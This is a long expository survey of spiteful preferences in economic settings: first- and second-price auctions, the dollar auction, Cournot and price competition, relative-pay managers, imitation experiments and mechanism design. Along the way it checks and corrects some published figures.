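The trade-off behind the equations still holds, but bids can no longer be a fixed fraction of value. *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions* (Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels, 2025) finds the same for bidders who differ in risk aversion. Their computed equilibrium bids are curved, while the bids of two equally risk-averse bidders would follow a straight line.

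Solving Sharma and Sandholm's example numerically, with both bidders sharing a highest bid of about 0.59, changes the winner. A, who values the item at 0.9, bids about 0.52, and B, who values it at 0.7, bids about 0.44, so the item goes to the bidder who values it more. The wrong bidder can still win when the values are closer. For example, if B's value is 0.75 and A's is 0.80, B wins by bidding about 0.47 against A's bid of about 0.45. At these spite weights, the auction never wastes more than about 0.1 in value.

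The exaggeration is also limited to part of the range. For low values, the true first-price bids approach those in the formula. At the top, both bidders bid 0.59 for an item worth 1. B, the more spiteful bidder, would bid 0.63 against someone as spiteful as himself, while A would bid 0.52 against her own equal, so B bids less and A bids more when they face each other.

Sharma and Sandholm conclude that the second-price auction earns more when bidders are about equally spiteful, and the first-price auction earns more when their spite differs a lot. With spite weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they report average revenue of 0.63 in the first-price auction and 0.49 in the second-price auction. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the first-price auction earns 0.37 and the second-price auction 0.42.

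The first pair of figures is wrong even for the assumed bids, which would raise only about 0.50 and 0.46. The assumed second-price bids also have a flaw. The very spiteful bidder bids at least 0.47 whatever her value, while a mildly spiteful rival with a value near 0 bids almost nothing, though he could bid up to 0.47 and raise her price with no risk of winning. When both bidders have the same highest bid in the first-price auction and the same lowest bid in the second-price auction, numerical solutions give average revenues of about 0.41 and 0.50 respectively, so the second-price auction still earns more. This example therefore doesn't establish a reversal, though one may exist for some other distribution of values.

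### When values are known, the price is open to bargaining

Bidders who know each other's values face a different problem, even if they are equally spiteful. Sharma and Sandholm return to the case in which A values the item at 5, B values it at 10, and both have α = 0.1. A is indifferent between winning and losing at a price of about 5.5, and B is indifferent at about 9.5.

At any price between 5.5 and 9.5, A would rather lose and B would rather win. Every price in this range is an equilibrium of the sealed first-price auction. If A bids 8, B does best to bid slightly more. If B will bid no more than 6, A does best to bid just below him. Both want B to win, but A wants him to pay 9.5 and he wants to pay 5.5. Sharma and Sandholm call this a bargaining problem.

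The range narrows as bidders become more spiteful. It runs from 5 to 10 when α = 0 and shrinks to its midpoint, 7.5, when α = 1, so bidders with a relative-payoff objective have nothing to bargain over.

An open auction settles the matter, in A's favor if the price rises and in B's if it falls. In an English auction, A can safely stay in until 9.5 because she knows B will not leave earlier, so he pays 9.5. In a Dutch auction, B can let the price fall. A might like him to believe that she will stop the clock at 8, but she would lose by buying at that price, so she waits. She is willing to buy only once the price reaches 5.5, and B stops the clock just before that. The sealed first-price auction offers the same choices as the Dutch one, but A commits to her bid before she learns whether her threat has worked.

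To push the price to 9.5, A must know both how spiteful B is and how much he values the item. If she overestimates his limit, she wins the item and pays nearly twice the 5 it is worth to her.

### Spite toward one rival among several

With three or more bidders, spite may be aimed at one of them. Suppose A has a spite weight of 0.6 toward B and none toward C, and that B and C are selfish. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, A cannot direct her bid at B alone. If she raises it, the rival she newly beats is as likely to be C as B, so she bids as if she had a weight of 0.3 toward each. Sharma and Sandholm's formula gives a bid of 0.74 of her value, compared with 0.67 for a selfish bidder. The averaging is sound, but the size of the increase is doubtful near the top of the range, for the reason given above.

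Their general formula also gives less weight to A's dislike of a rival who is spiteful himself, because such a rival bids close to his value and beating him prevents only a small profit.

An English auction lets a spiteful bidder target particular rivals more precisely if she can see who is still bidding. In the equilibrium they describe, a bidder stays in until the price passes both her own value and, for each remaining rival, the price at which she would quit if she faced only him. Suppose A's value is 0.3 and her spite weight is 0.5 toward B and zero toward C. Against B alone, she would stay until about 0.53. She keeps bidding past 0.3 while B is active, but if he drops out at 0.4, she leaves too and C gets the item for 0.4.

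### Knowing how spiteful the rival is

All these equilibria assume that bidders know each other's spite weights. An oil company may have a fair idea of how much a competitor would gain from weakening it, but personal malice is harder to judge.

Sharma and Sandholm simulated the same bidders meeting repeatedly. After each round, every bidder sees what spite the others have expressed and adjusts her own in response. The bidders quickly reached the expressed spites in the formula, wherever they started. For instance, with true weights of 0.1 and 0.7, bidders who begin by expressing their true spite move to about 0.06 and 1.75, then 0.04 and 1.93, and approach 0.03 and 2.1. Sharma and Sandholm left a bound on the speed of convergence to later work, but one follows from the margin equations. Every two rounds, the error in a bidder's margin is multiplied by α_A × α_B, which is 0.07 here.

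Bidders in this simulation observe expressed spite directly, which skips the hard part of learning. Real bidders see at most a bid, and a high bid may come from spite or from a high value for the item. Telling the two apart would take many auctions and some knowledge of how the rival's values vary. The process also leads to the formula's bids, which are not quite an equilibrium in a first-price auction.

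In a one-off sale, bidders may assume that others are like themselves, a mistake psychologists call false consensus. Bichler and colleagues analyse it in a first-price auction with two bidders. One is selfish and risk-neutral and bids half her value. The other bids a larger fraction of her value, which Bichler and colleagues attribute to risk aversion, though spite would produce the same bids. They prove that the aggressive bidder earns more money than the selfish one as long as the aggressive bidder bids less than about 0.73 of her value, though both earn less than two selfish bidders would.

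A bidder with α = 1 who takes her rival to be equally spiteful bids two thirds of her value. Against a selfish rival, her average payoff is 0.135 and the rival's is 0.125, whereas each would earn 0.167 if both were selfish. She earns less than she would if both were selfish but more than her rival, which a relative-payoff objective rewards. The large misallocation does occur here. For example, with a value of 0.7 she bids 0.47 and beats a selfish rival who values the item at 0.9 and bids 0.45.

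### The dollar auction

In the auctions so far, a losing bidder pays nothing. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a game in which the loser pays too. Two players take turns bidding for a dollar, and the higher bidder gets it, but both pay their last bids. A player who has bid 95 cents and been outbid at a dollar can quit and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the other player stops. The other player then faces a similar choice. In classroom and laboratory versions, the dollar has often sold for well over a dollar. The game has become a standard model of arms races and lobbying contests.

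O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, showed that selfish players should not escalate. If each has $2.50 and bids go up in nickels, the player who moves first should bid 60 cents and the other should not bid.

The argument works backwards from the $2.50 budget. A selfish player won't add a dollar to her own bid to win a dollar, so her largest raise is 95 cents. From $1.55 she can therefore jump to $2.50 and end the auction. Her rival's bid is lower, so he would have to add at least a dollar to reach $2.50, and if he raised by less, she would bid $2.50 herself. A player who reaches $1.55 has in effect won. By the same argument, so has a player who reaches 60 cents, because she can jump from there to $1.55. O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction is "not innately a trap" and that it exploits some irrationality in the bidders.

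Other theorists have found escalation among rational players under different assumptions. Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, confirmed O'Neill's result for bids in fixed steps, but found equilibria with escalating bids in a more general model. Gabrielle Demange (1992) showed that uncertainty about the players' strength can also lead to escalation.

Spite is another possible explanation for escalation. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015) starts with a selfish player who follows O'Neill's strategy and doesn't suspect that his opponent is spiteful. With budgets of $2.50, he opens at 60 cents. If she cares far more about his losses than about her own money, she bids 65 cents. He raises his bid to $1.55, expecting her to give up because a selfish player would not pay another $1.85 for a dollar. She bids $2.50.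 He loses $1.55, and she loses $1.50 even after winning the dollar.

Her response depends on her spite weight, α. (Waniek and colleagues use a scale on which a coefficient of 1/2 corresponds to α = 1.) If α is below 0.55, she lets him have the dollar for 60 cents. Between 0.55 and 1, she bids $1.55 and he quits, which costs her 55 cents and him 60. Above 1, she draws him on to the end. At exactly 1, she is indifferent between the last two options because either way she finishes five cents ahead of him.

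In a dollar auction, a purely malicious bidder can do more harm with a smaller budget than with a larger one. If her selfish opponent knows that she has more money than he does, he opens at 95 cents, she bids a dollar, and he quits, losing 95 cents. If she has $2.50 and he has more, he knows he can outlast her, so he keeps bidding until he wins the dollar for $2.55, a loss of $1.55.

These results depend on a victim who misjudges his opponent. *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players* (Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2017) examines two players who both act strategically and know each other's spite. If both have α of at least 1, they spend most of their money. They raise each other by the minimum until one bids $1.50, and the other then jumps to $2.50. The winner pays $2.50 for a dollar and the loser pays $1.50 for nothing, so each loses $1.50 and the auctioneer collects $4.

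For players with a relative-payoff objective, this is a draw, worth no more to either than if nobody had bid. But neither wants to quit early, because a player who stops a nickel behind leaves the other 95 cents better off than herself. Even if the two take over a contest that somebody else began, a player with α = 1 stops only when the rival's bid is already at least a dollar above her own, so that the extra he pays offsets the prize.

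The budget sets the damage. With $100 each, the same two players would each lose $99.

Milder spite leads to less fighting than this. When one player has α below 1 and the other has α of at least 1, the less spiteful player usually stays out and the other takes the dollar for a nickel. The less spiteful player fights only if the budgets are small relative to the prize or her α is close enough to 1; with budgets of $2.50 each, her α must exceed about 0.61. When both players have α below 1, a single well-chosen bid normally ends the auction. If both have α = 0.25, the opening bid is 10 cents. If both have α = 0.5, nobody bids, because the lowest bid that would deter a reply is $1.05.

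When players know each other's preferences, this model produces long escalation mainly if each cares at least as much about the other's loss as about her own gain. If they care less than that, escalation occurs only when a player misjudges her opponent.

People in experiments do not fit either pattern closely. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), 1,395 people played 30 rounds of a similar auction for a 100-point prize, some against each other and some against a program. The median pair's average closing price was 50 points, but 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the prize. Bids had no upper limit, and a player who finished with a negative balance lost only her bonus, so high bids were less risky than they are in the theory. For the typical participant, a little over half of the amount she added to the price came from raising her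 own bid when she was already ahead. Such a raise takes nothing from the rival directly. It may be an attempt to deter the rival from overtaking her, as O'Neill's opening bid does, so a price above the prize is weak evidence that the bidders wanted to hurt each other.

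## Spite in markets without an auctioneer

A spiteful bidder hurts a rival by making him pay more. A firm that sells to the public can hurt a competitor by selling more or charging less, because either lowers the price the competitor can get. The firms' customers then benefit, as the seller does in an auction.

### Two firms choosing quantities

In Antoine Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles where buyers take the total. Suppose firms A and B make quantities a and b of the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 − a − b. A's material payoff is its profit, a × (12 − a − b).

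When A produces one more unit, it earns the price of that unit but lowers the price of everything else it sells. If A is selfish, the two effects balance when it produces a = (12 − b)/2. B makes the same calculation, so in equilibrium both produce 4, the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

If A has a spite weight of α, it maximizes its own profit minus α times B's, which is

(a − αb) × (12 − a − b)

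and its best output is

a = (12 − (1 − α)b) / 2

At α = 1, b drops out of the formula and A produces 6 whatever B does. A larger b lowers the price, which makes an extra unit less profitable for A, but it also makes B lose more when A pushes the price down further. For a firm with a relative-payoff objective, these effects cancel.

In the table, the consumers' gain is the most that buyers would have been willing to pay, minus what they did pay.

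| The two firms | Outputs | Price | Profits | Consumers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both selfish | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 | 64 |
| one with α = 1, one selfish | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| both with α = 1 | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 72 | 72 |

Two firms with α = 1 compete away their entire profit. Consumers gain more than the firms lose, whereas in an auction between equally spiteful bidders the seller's gain was exactly the bidders' loss. Selfish firms hold back output to keep the price up, so some people go without the product even though they would pay more than it costs to make. Spite makes the firms supply these people too, which creates the extra gain.

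This benefit has limits. If production is costly and both firms have α above 1, they sell below cost. A spiteful firm may also drive its rival out. If each firm in the middle row had a fixed cost of 10, the selfish firm would lose 1 and might close. If it did, the spiteful firm would still produce 6, the price would rise from 3 to 6, and the consumers' gain would fall from 40.5 to 18.

### How spite can pay

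In the middle row the spiteful firm earns 18, which is more than the 16 it would earn if it were selfish. Each firm would also earn 18 if the two colluded perfectly, producing 3 each at a price of 6.

The gain comes from B's reaction. If A raised its output from 4 to 6 and B stayed at 4, the price would fall to 2, and A would earn 12 and B 8. A would have given up 4 to cost B 8. But B's best response to an output of 6 is to cut its own to 3, which raises the price to 3 and A's profit to 18. If A were selfish, it could still announce that it will produce 6, but B would have no reason to believe it, since A would earn more by producing less. If B knows that A is spiteful, the announcement is credible.

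For other spite weights, a spiteful firm facing a selfish one earns 144(1 + α)/(3 + α)². This is more than 16 for any α between 0 and 3, and largest at α = 1.

A profits from its spite only if B knows about it. If B thinks A is selfish, B produces 4 and A earns only 12. In a market that lasts, B can learn of A's spite from its past output, but in a one-off encounter hidden spite only reduces A's profit.

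In a second-price auction, a lone spiteful bidder only loses money, even when the rival knows about the spite, because a selfish rival bids her value regardless.

Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, look for the general conditions under which a spiteful player does well. A player with "negatively interdependent" preferences cares about her own material payoff and about its ratio to the average payoff, which is a slightly different formula from a spite weight. The players know each other's objectives, and the game is symmetric, so nobody has an advantage except through what she wants. With one such player among selfish ones, Koçkesen and colleagues prove that she earns strictly more than they do in two kinds of game, provided that she and they choose different actions:

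- games of strategic complements, where a player has more reason to raise her action when others raise theirs, as with prices;
- games of strategic substitutes, where she has less reason to, as with quantities, if a higher action by one player always hurts the others (or always helps them), the game among selfish players has a unique equilibrium, and everybody's payoff is positive.

With two players and strategic complements, the selfish player cannot be ahead in equilibrium, because the spiteful player could then gain by copying him. His action is the best reply to hers, and because the actions are complements, it is an even better choice when the other player also uses it. Copying him would therefore earn her more money and bring her level with him, so the original actions cannot have been an equilibrium.

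The uniqueness condition matters, as Koçkesen and colleagues show with a "hawk-dove" game. The two players get 10 each if both yield, 15 and 5 if one fights and the other yields, and 1 each if both fight. A mildly spiteful player (α below 2/7) who expects her selfish opponent to fight will still yield, and gets 5 to his 15. In *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, Hehenkamp finds that the spiteful player's advantage extends beyond the two classes above, and applies the analysis to two-player contests in which people spend money to win a prize.

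### Two firms choosing prices

These theorems compare a spiteful player with her selfish rival, and beating the rival is not the same as earning more than she would have earned by being selfish. A market in which firms set prices shows the difference. Suppose that A and B sell similar but not identical products, again at no cost, and that each firm sells

12 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price

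Two selfish firms each charge 4 and earn 32. A spiteful firm with α = 1 charges 3 whatever its rival does, and a selfish rival responds by charging 3.75. The spiteful firm then earns 29.25 and the selfish one 28.1. As the theorem implies, the spiteful firm earns more than its rival, but it earns 2.75 less than it would if both firms were selfish.

When A raises its output, B produces less, which helps A, but when A cuts its price, B cuts its price too, which hurts A. If both firms have α = 1, each charges 3 and earns 27. They keep most of their profit because each has customers who prefer its product, so a price cut takes less from the rival than it would if the products were identical.

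### Managers paid to beat a rival

A firm's owners can give it a spite weight by tying its managers' pay to how the firm does relative to its competitors. They may do this because they can't see how hard a manager works, and profit also depends on whether the industry has a good or bad year. Pay based on profit alone would reward the manager for luck, but comparing her firm with its competitors cancels out the luck they share. Koçkesen and colleagues credit this argument to Bengt Holmström's 1982 work and point out that such pay may also bring an unintended strategic advantage.

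Owners might also choose a relative-profit objective for the strategic advantage it gives them. John Vickers (1984) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) showed that in a Cournot market with a straight-line demand curve, a firm whose manager puts some weight on relative profit or on sales can earn more than a firm that maximizes profit. Koçkesen and colleagues extended this result to curved demand and costs. In their model, one owner writes a public contract for her manager and the other firm maximizes profit. They proved that in every equilibrium she puts some weight on relative profit, because a small weight raises her own profit.

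If both owners can do this, neither keeps the advantage. In the duopoly with price 12 − Q, suppose each owner chooses an α for her manager and sees the other's choice before production starts. In equilibrium both choose α = 1/3, each firm produces 4.5 and earns 13.5, and customers pay 3. If both managers were selfish, each firm would earn 16 and customers would pay 4, but an owner who went back to a selfish manager alone would earn 12.96. Both owners therefore earn less with spiteful managers, even though each uses spite only to raise her own profit.

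Owners would not go as far as hiring managers with α = 1. If the rival's manager has α = 1, an owner does best by hiring a selfish manager, who earns her a profit of 9. Hiring a second manager with α = 1 would leave both firms with zero profit.

The contracts also have to be public and hard to change. Suppose A's manager has α = 1 and B has cut its output to 3. A's owner could now raise profit from 18 to 20.25 by privately telling her manager to produce 4.5 instead of 6. If B suspects that she will, it has no reason to cut back in the first place. Koçkesen and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which Michael Katz had raised in 1991. A manager who really hates the competitor is more useful here than one with a contract, because the owner can't change the manager's feelings.

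When firms compete on price, an owner who wants profit should choose a manager who is slightly friendly to the rival. In the price-setting example, the best α for A's owner is about −0.26. The manager charges a little more, the rival follows, and A earns 32.1 instead of 32. Relative-profit pay may still be worth using there to filter out luck, but its effect on competition reduces the owner's profit.

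### Survival by rank

Economists have often defended the assumption of selfish profit maximization by arguing that firms may not consciously maximize profit, but those that fail to do so will go under. Milton Friedman made this argument famous. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that it isn't generally true when firms have market power. A firm can give up some profit, lowering its own chance of survival, in a way that harms its profit-maximizing competitors even more. It is then more likely to survive than they are.

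In the selfish duopoly, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If one raises its output to 5, the price falls to 3, and it earns 15 while its rival earns 12. It gives up 1 in profit, but its rival loses 4. If the less profitable firm fails, the profit-maximizer is in danger.

Schaffer's condition for a strategy to survive in a population of N, as Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, set it out, is that a lone deviator must earn less than the others do. Let everybody use strategy x and let one player switch to y. Consider the switcher's payoff minus the payoff of each of the others. If y is the same as x, this difference is zero because all the players are alike. If x is to survive, the difference must be negative for every other y. So x is the choice that maximizes

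own payoff − average payoff of the N − 1 others

when the others also use x. This is a spite weight of 1/(N − 1) on each rival, which approaches zero as the population grows. Nobody in the population has to feel spite or even know what the others earn. Removing whoever ranks lowest is enough, and the same would apply to bidding software whose developers keep only the top-ranked versions.

When each firm in a Cournot market maximizes the difference between its own profit and the average rival's, the outcome is competitive for any number of firms. An extra unit of output lowers the price for everyone. If all the firms sell the same amount, the lower price costs a firm exactly as much as it costs the average rival, so the difference between their profits doesn't change. Each firm therefore expands until an extra unit sells for no more than it costs to make, just as it would if it had no influence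 over the price.

In Schaffer's argument, the other firms carry on as before while the deviator pulls ahead, whereas in the result of Koçkesen and colleagues they know about the spiteful player and adjust. Koçkesen and colleagues show that a spiteful player can have an advantage over rivals who adjust only if she could also gain on rivals who don't, though being able to do so does not guarantee that advantage.

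The argument also depends on which firms a firm competes with for survival. If survival depends on profit relative to firms in every market, two spiteful firms that wipe out each other's profits will both disappear, while a pair of selfish firms elsewhere prospers. Suppose firms meet in random pairs, recognize each other's type and earn the profits in the table above. A rare spiteful firm mostly meets selfish ones and earns nearly 18, so its type spreads. Once spiteful firms are common, they mostly meet each other and earn nothing. The two types do equally well when 2 firms in 11 are spiteful. Koçkesen and colleagues cite work on random pairs and on neighbours arranged in a circle in which even altruism can survive. Selection therefore favors spite most strongly in a small, closed group whose members compete with one another for survival.

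### Copying the most successful firm

Firms may also copy a successful competitor without anyone going bankrupt. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1996) studies firms that usually choose their output by imitating whichever firm did best, but occasionally try another quantity at random. If these random choices are rare enough, the firms produce the competitive, or Walrasian, output almost all the time.

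Suppose both firms in the duopoly produce 4. If one raises its output to 5, it earns 15 and its rival earns 12. The rival copies it, and both now earn 10. If one then produces 6, it earns 6 and the other earns 5, and once the other copies it, both earn nothing. A firm that drops back from 6 to 5 earns 5, but its rival earns 6 and so does not copy it. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most, and an imitator overlooks that its own expansion will lower the price. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper 2001) extends the result to a wider class of games, including the overuse of common resources and contests for a prize.

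According to Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, two earlier experiments supported the theory. Participants who knew only enough to work out a best reply settled at the Cournot equilibrium. When they could also see each other's outputs and profits, they moved toward the competitive output, although selfish players who already know their best reply have no use for the extra information. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors’ actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, found that showing participants each rival's actions and profits made competition fiercer than showing them only the average action.

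Apesteguia and colleagues noticed that the theory should fail if firms differ even slightly in their fixed costs. A firm with a small cost advantage can change its output a little and still have the highest profit, so the others copy it even when it moves away from the competitive output. In the long run, the firms should spend some time at every common output level. In their simulations, a small cost advantage for one firm raised profits by more than 35%.

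They tested this with 45 students in London, who played in fixed groups of three for 60 rounds. Each student chose an output between 20 and 40, and the price was 120 − Q, where Q was the group's total output. The output per student was 20 under perfect collusion, 30 in the Cournot equilibrium and 40 under competition. The students did not know how their payoffs were calculated, but after each round they saw what everyone in the group had chosen and earned. Seven groups had identical costs, and in the other eight one student received a small hidden bonus each round.

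Average output was 34.1 without the bonus and 34.7 with it, a difference well within chance. The most common choice in both cases was 40. Profits were 39.8% and 42.2% below the Cournot level. The cost difference that should have undermined the theory had no visible effect, but average output was also less than halfway from the Cournot level to the competitive level.

Sixty rounds were too few to show how play develops in the long run. Friedman and colleagues had groups of two and three play 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, using a different demand curve. With two firms, the collusive output was 0.1, the Cournot output 3 and the competitive output 6, with profits of 69, 40 and 10 per round. In the first 50 rounds, play became very competitive, as in the earlier experiments. Output then fell, often reaching the Cournot level after about 100 rounds. It kept falling, to almost full collusion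 in the pairs and to well below the Cournot level on average in the groups of three.

The participants apparently never learned their best replies. Models that Friedman and colleagues fitted to individual behavior suggest that people stopped imitating the top earner and adopted two other simple habits. They matched what the others produced, which punishes a rival for expanding and rewards him for cutting back. They also repeated changes that had raised their own profit and reversed those that had lowered it.

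None of these experiments shows that participants wanted to hurt each other. Imitation led to the same outcome as spite would have, and participants stopped imitating when it kept losing them money. People who valued relative payoff for its own sake would have had no reason to stop, because two such people earn the same amount as each other whether they collude or earn nothing.

### Large markets

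All the effects so far depend on firms being able to move the price. With N selfish firms and no costs, the price in the example market is 12/(N + 1), which is 4 for two firms, 1.09 for ten and 0.12 for a hundred. If the firms care about their lead over the average rival, the price is 0 whatever N is. Spite therefore lowers the price by 4 with two firms but by only 0.12 with a hundred.

Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, analyse the extreme case, an economy in which consumers take prices as given and firms maximize profit. Consumers may be envious, spiteful or altruistic. The market outcome is nonetheless exactly the one that selfish consumers would produce, if two conditions hold:

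- each person's ranking of the bundles of goods she could buy for herself does not depend on what other people have or could afford;
- with everyone else's position fixed, she always prefers more for herself.

The first condition, separability, allows a person to mind her neighbour's prosperity as long as it doesn't change what she buys. It rules out wanting a larger car because her neighbour has bought one. The spiteful utility used for bidders is separable. Dufwenberg and colleagues also prove the converse: if people's demand varies smoothly with prices and income and never depends on others, their preferences must be separable.

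A price-taking consumer can't affect her neighbour's income or the prices he faces, so she can't affect what he can buy. The spite term in her utility is therefore fixed, and she buys the bundle she likes best, just as a selfish consumer would. As a result, shopping data from a competitive market can't show whether shoppers are spiteful or selfish.

As a market grows, a firm can do less harm to any one competitor, but the total harm it can do may not shrink. If its extra output moves the price a thousandth as much as before but affects a thousand times as many rivals, their combined loss is the same. Spite becomes harmless in a large market if a firm cares about its average rival, or about a few particular ones. But a firm that put the same fixed negative weight on every rival's profit would still want to overproduce, so it would be poorly described as a price taker.

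The assumption that firms maximize profit can also fail when owners are spiteful. Dufwenberg and colleagues imagine a company in which many small shareholders together hold a majority and one rich investor holds the rest. The company's profit matters far more to the investor than to any small shareholder, so if the small shareholders envy him, they may vote to reduce it.

Even where spite leaves prices and purchases unchanged, it affects whether the outcome is good by the participants' own standards. In an example that Dufwenberg and colleagues call the "Hateful Society", each of two people judges an outcome by her own well-being minus twice the other's. Destroying all their goods is then efficient by the usual definition, because no other allocation would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

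## Auction rules that exploit spite and rules that resist it

A seller who faces spiteful bidders can choose rules that turn their spite into revenue, or rules that give them no reason to bid differently from selfish bidders. Someone selling a painting may want the extra money. A government selling licences may care more about getting them to the companies that will use them best, and may not want one company to pay extra because another wanted to hurt it.

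### The auction that earns the most

Myerson's 1981 paper also worked out which auction earns the most from selfish bidders. His method gives each bidder a virtual value, which is the extra revenue the seller can expect from being willing to sell to her. Suppose a seller offers an item to a single bidder at a fixed price v. Lowering the price slightly adds a sale worth about v if her value is just below v, but brings in slightly less money if her value is higher. Weighing the two effects by their probabilities gives a virtual value of

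v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bidder with value v has a virtual value of 2v − 1, which is negative when v is below 1/2. In the auction that maximizes expected revenue, the seller sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value and keeps the item if every virtual value is negative. A second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2 does this. With two selfish bidders, it earns 5/12 on average, compared with 1/3 without the reserve.

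Tang and Sandholm extend Myerson's auction to spiteful and altruistic bidders. The item still goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, which they define more generally. They call the payment rule "less intuitive". A bidder's payment depends partly on her own report, bidders pay even if the seller keeps the item, and losers sometimes receive a subsidy when another bidder wins.

A case with two equally spiteful bidders and α below 1 shows where these features can come from. A bidder with a high value could pretend to have a low one, so the seller has to leave her some utility as a reward for revealing it. With selfish bidders, one unit of utility costs the seller one unit of money. With spiteful bidders, giving each of them a dollar raises each one's utility by only 1 − α, because each dislikes the other's dollar. The reward therefore costs 1/(1 − α) times as much, and the virtual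 value becomes

v − (1 − F(v)) / ((1 − α) f(v))

For evenly spread values and α = 0.5, this is 3v − 2, so the seller keeps the item unless a bidder values it at more than 2/3.

The payments also depend on what happens if a bidder stays away. Suppose the seller would then offer the item to the other bidder at 1/2, the best price for a lone buyer. That buyer would gain 1/8 on average, which would cost the absent bidder 1/16 in spite. Each bidder will therefore take part even if her utility is as low as −1/16, and the following rule takes advantage of this:

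- If the seller keeps the item, each bidder pays 1/8.
- If the seller sells it, let r be the winner's value minus either 2/3 or the loser's value, whichever is higher. The winner pays her value plus 1/8 minus 4r/3, and the loser pays 1/8 minus 2r/3.

If the values are 0.9 and 0.5, the winner pays about 0.71 and the loser receives about 0.03. The subsidy compensates the loser for the annoyance of seeing a rival profit. It also removes the winner's incentive to misreport her value. If she reported 1 instead of 0.9, her payment would fall by 0.033, but the loser would receive 0.067 more, and with α = 0.5 the two changes cancel.

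This rule earns 0.55 on average, compared with 0.50 in a second-price auction and 0.40 in a first-price auction with the same bidders. If the seller could make the harsher threat of giving the item to a bidder's rival for free, each bidder would pay 1/2 when the item went unsold, and revenue would average about 1.30, although the item is never worth more than 1 to anyone.

Their revenue equivalence theorem uses the same accounting. If two auctions always pick the same winner, their revenue can differ only if a bidder with the lowest possible value expects a different utility. With α = 0.5, a bidder with a value of 0 always loses. Her rival earns 0.2 on average in the first-price auction, which lowers her utility by 0.1, and 0.25 in the second-price auction, which lowers it by 0.125. Bidders with higher values are worse off in the second-price auction by the same amount, and the seller collects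 the difference. Comparing a single type of bidder is therefore enough to confirm the ranking that Brandt and colleagues found by comparing bids.

### Selling nothing at any price

Chen and Micali take the threat to its extreme with a mechanism that never sells the item yet can raise any amount the seller chooses. The seller needs to know only that one bidder, A, has a spite weight of at least some positive number ℓ toward another bidder, B. The seller does not need to know anyone's value for the item or how spiteful B is.

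Each bidder says yes or no to taking part. Suppose there are two bidders, the seller wants to raise at least 100 dollars, and ℓ = 0.1. The payments are then:

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| **A says yes** | A pays 101, B receives 0.50 | A receives 1, B receives nothing |
| **A says no** | A pays nothing, B receives 1,020 | neither pays or receives anything |

B should say yes whatever A does, because he then receives 50 cents or 1,020 dollars instead of nothing. If he feels spite toward A, he has another reason to say yes, since doing so can cost A money.

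If B says no, A gains a dollar by saying yes. If B says yes, A either says yes and pays 101 dollars while B receives 50 cents, or says no and pays nothing while B receives 1,020 dollars. With a spite weight of exactly 0.1, saying yes is as bad for her as losing 101.05 dollars, and saying no is as bad as losing 102. The gap is wider if she is more spiteful. Saying yes is therefore strictly dominant for both bidders, meaning that it is better than saying no whatever the other does. When both say yes, the seller keeps the item and 100.50 dollars.

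In general, with n bidders, the seller can set the revenue target P as high as it likes. A pays P + n − 1, and the threatened payment to B is (P + n)/ℓ. Any other bidders receive a dollar each for saying yes.

Chen and Micali follow the usual principle that bidders must be free to opt out without paying. A can opt out, but doing so triggers a payment that she would give 102 dollars to prevent. This makes the mechanism closer to extortion than to a sale. They acknowledge that the large payment is only a threat and that a seller's ability to make it credible "cannot be taken for granted". In the example, the seller must be able to pay about ten times what it hopes to collect.

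The result also assumes that A has the money and that her spite grows in proportion to the sums involved. An oil company may lose 10 cents in future profit for each dollar that a competitor gains today, but the competitor's billionth dollar may do much less harm than its first, because the competitor can spend only so much on drilling. If A's true weight were 0.05, B's gain of 1,020 dollars would be only as bad for her as losing 51 dollars, so she would say no and the seller would owe B the 1,020. Collusion would cause the same loss, because A would accept if B secretly offered her a dollar to say no.

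The mechanism is more useful for measuring how much power a threat can give a seller than for raising money in practice. An outside payment to a rival can hurt a spiteful bidder without limit, whereas in an ordinary auction the rival can gain at most the value of the item.

### What a second-price auction guarantees

Chen and Micali warn that when bidders are spiteful, the revenue from a second-price auction can be as little as half of the usual benchmark, the second-highest value. A seller who knows nothing about the bidders' spite might expect a higher price, because spite pushes the price up in equilibrium.

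The equilibrium calculations assume that each bidder correctly predicts how the others will bid. Chen and Micali assume only that nobody makes a dominated bid, one that is never better than some other bid and sometimes worse. With three bidders who know each other's values, some may then bid low. Suppose A and B each value the item at 100, C values it at 0, and all have α = 1. C may bid 55, hoping to make the winner pay more. If A and B bid only 50, C wins and pays 50, which gives A a utility of 50. If A had bid 100 instead, she would have won at 55 and gained only 45, so her low bid was sensible. The seller gets 50, instead of the 100 that the winner would pay if A and B both bid their values.

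A spiteful bidder can gain by letting a rival with a low value win at a loss. The lowest undominated bid for a bidder with value v is (v + αw)/(1 + α), the price at which she is indifferent between winning and losing to the rival with the lowest value, w. With only two bidders, revenue cannot fall below the lower value, because the bidder with that value has no rival with a lower one.

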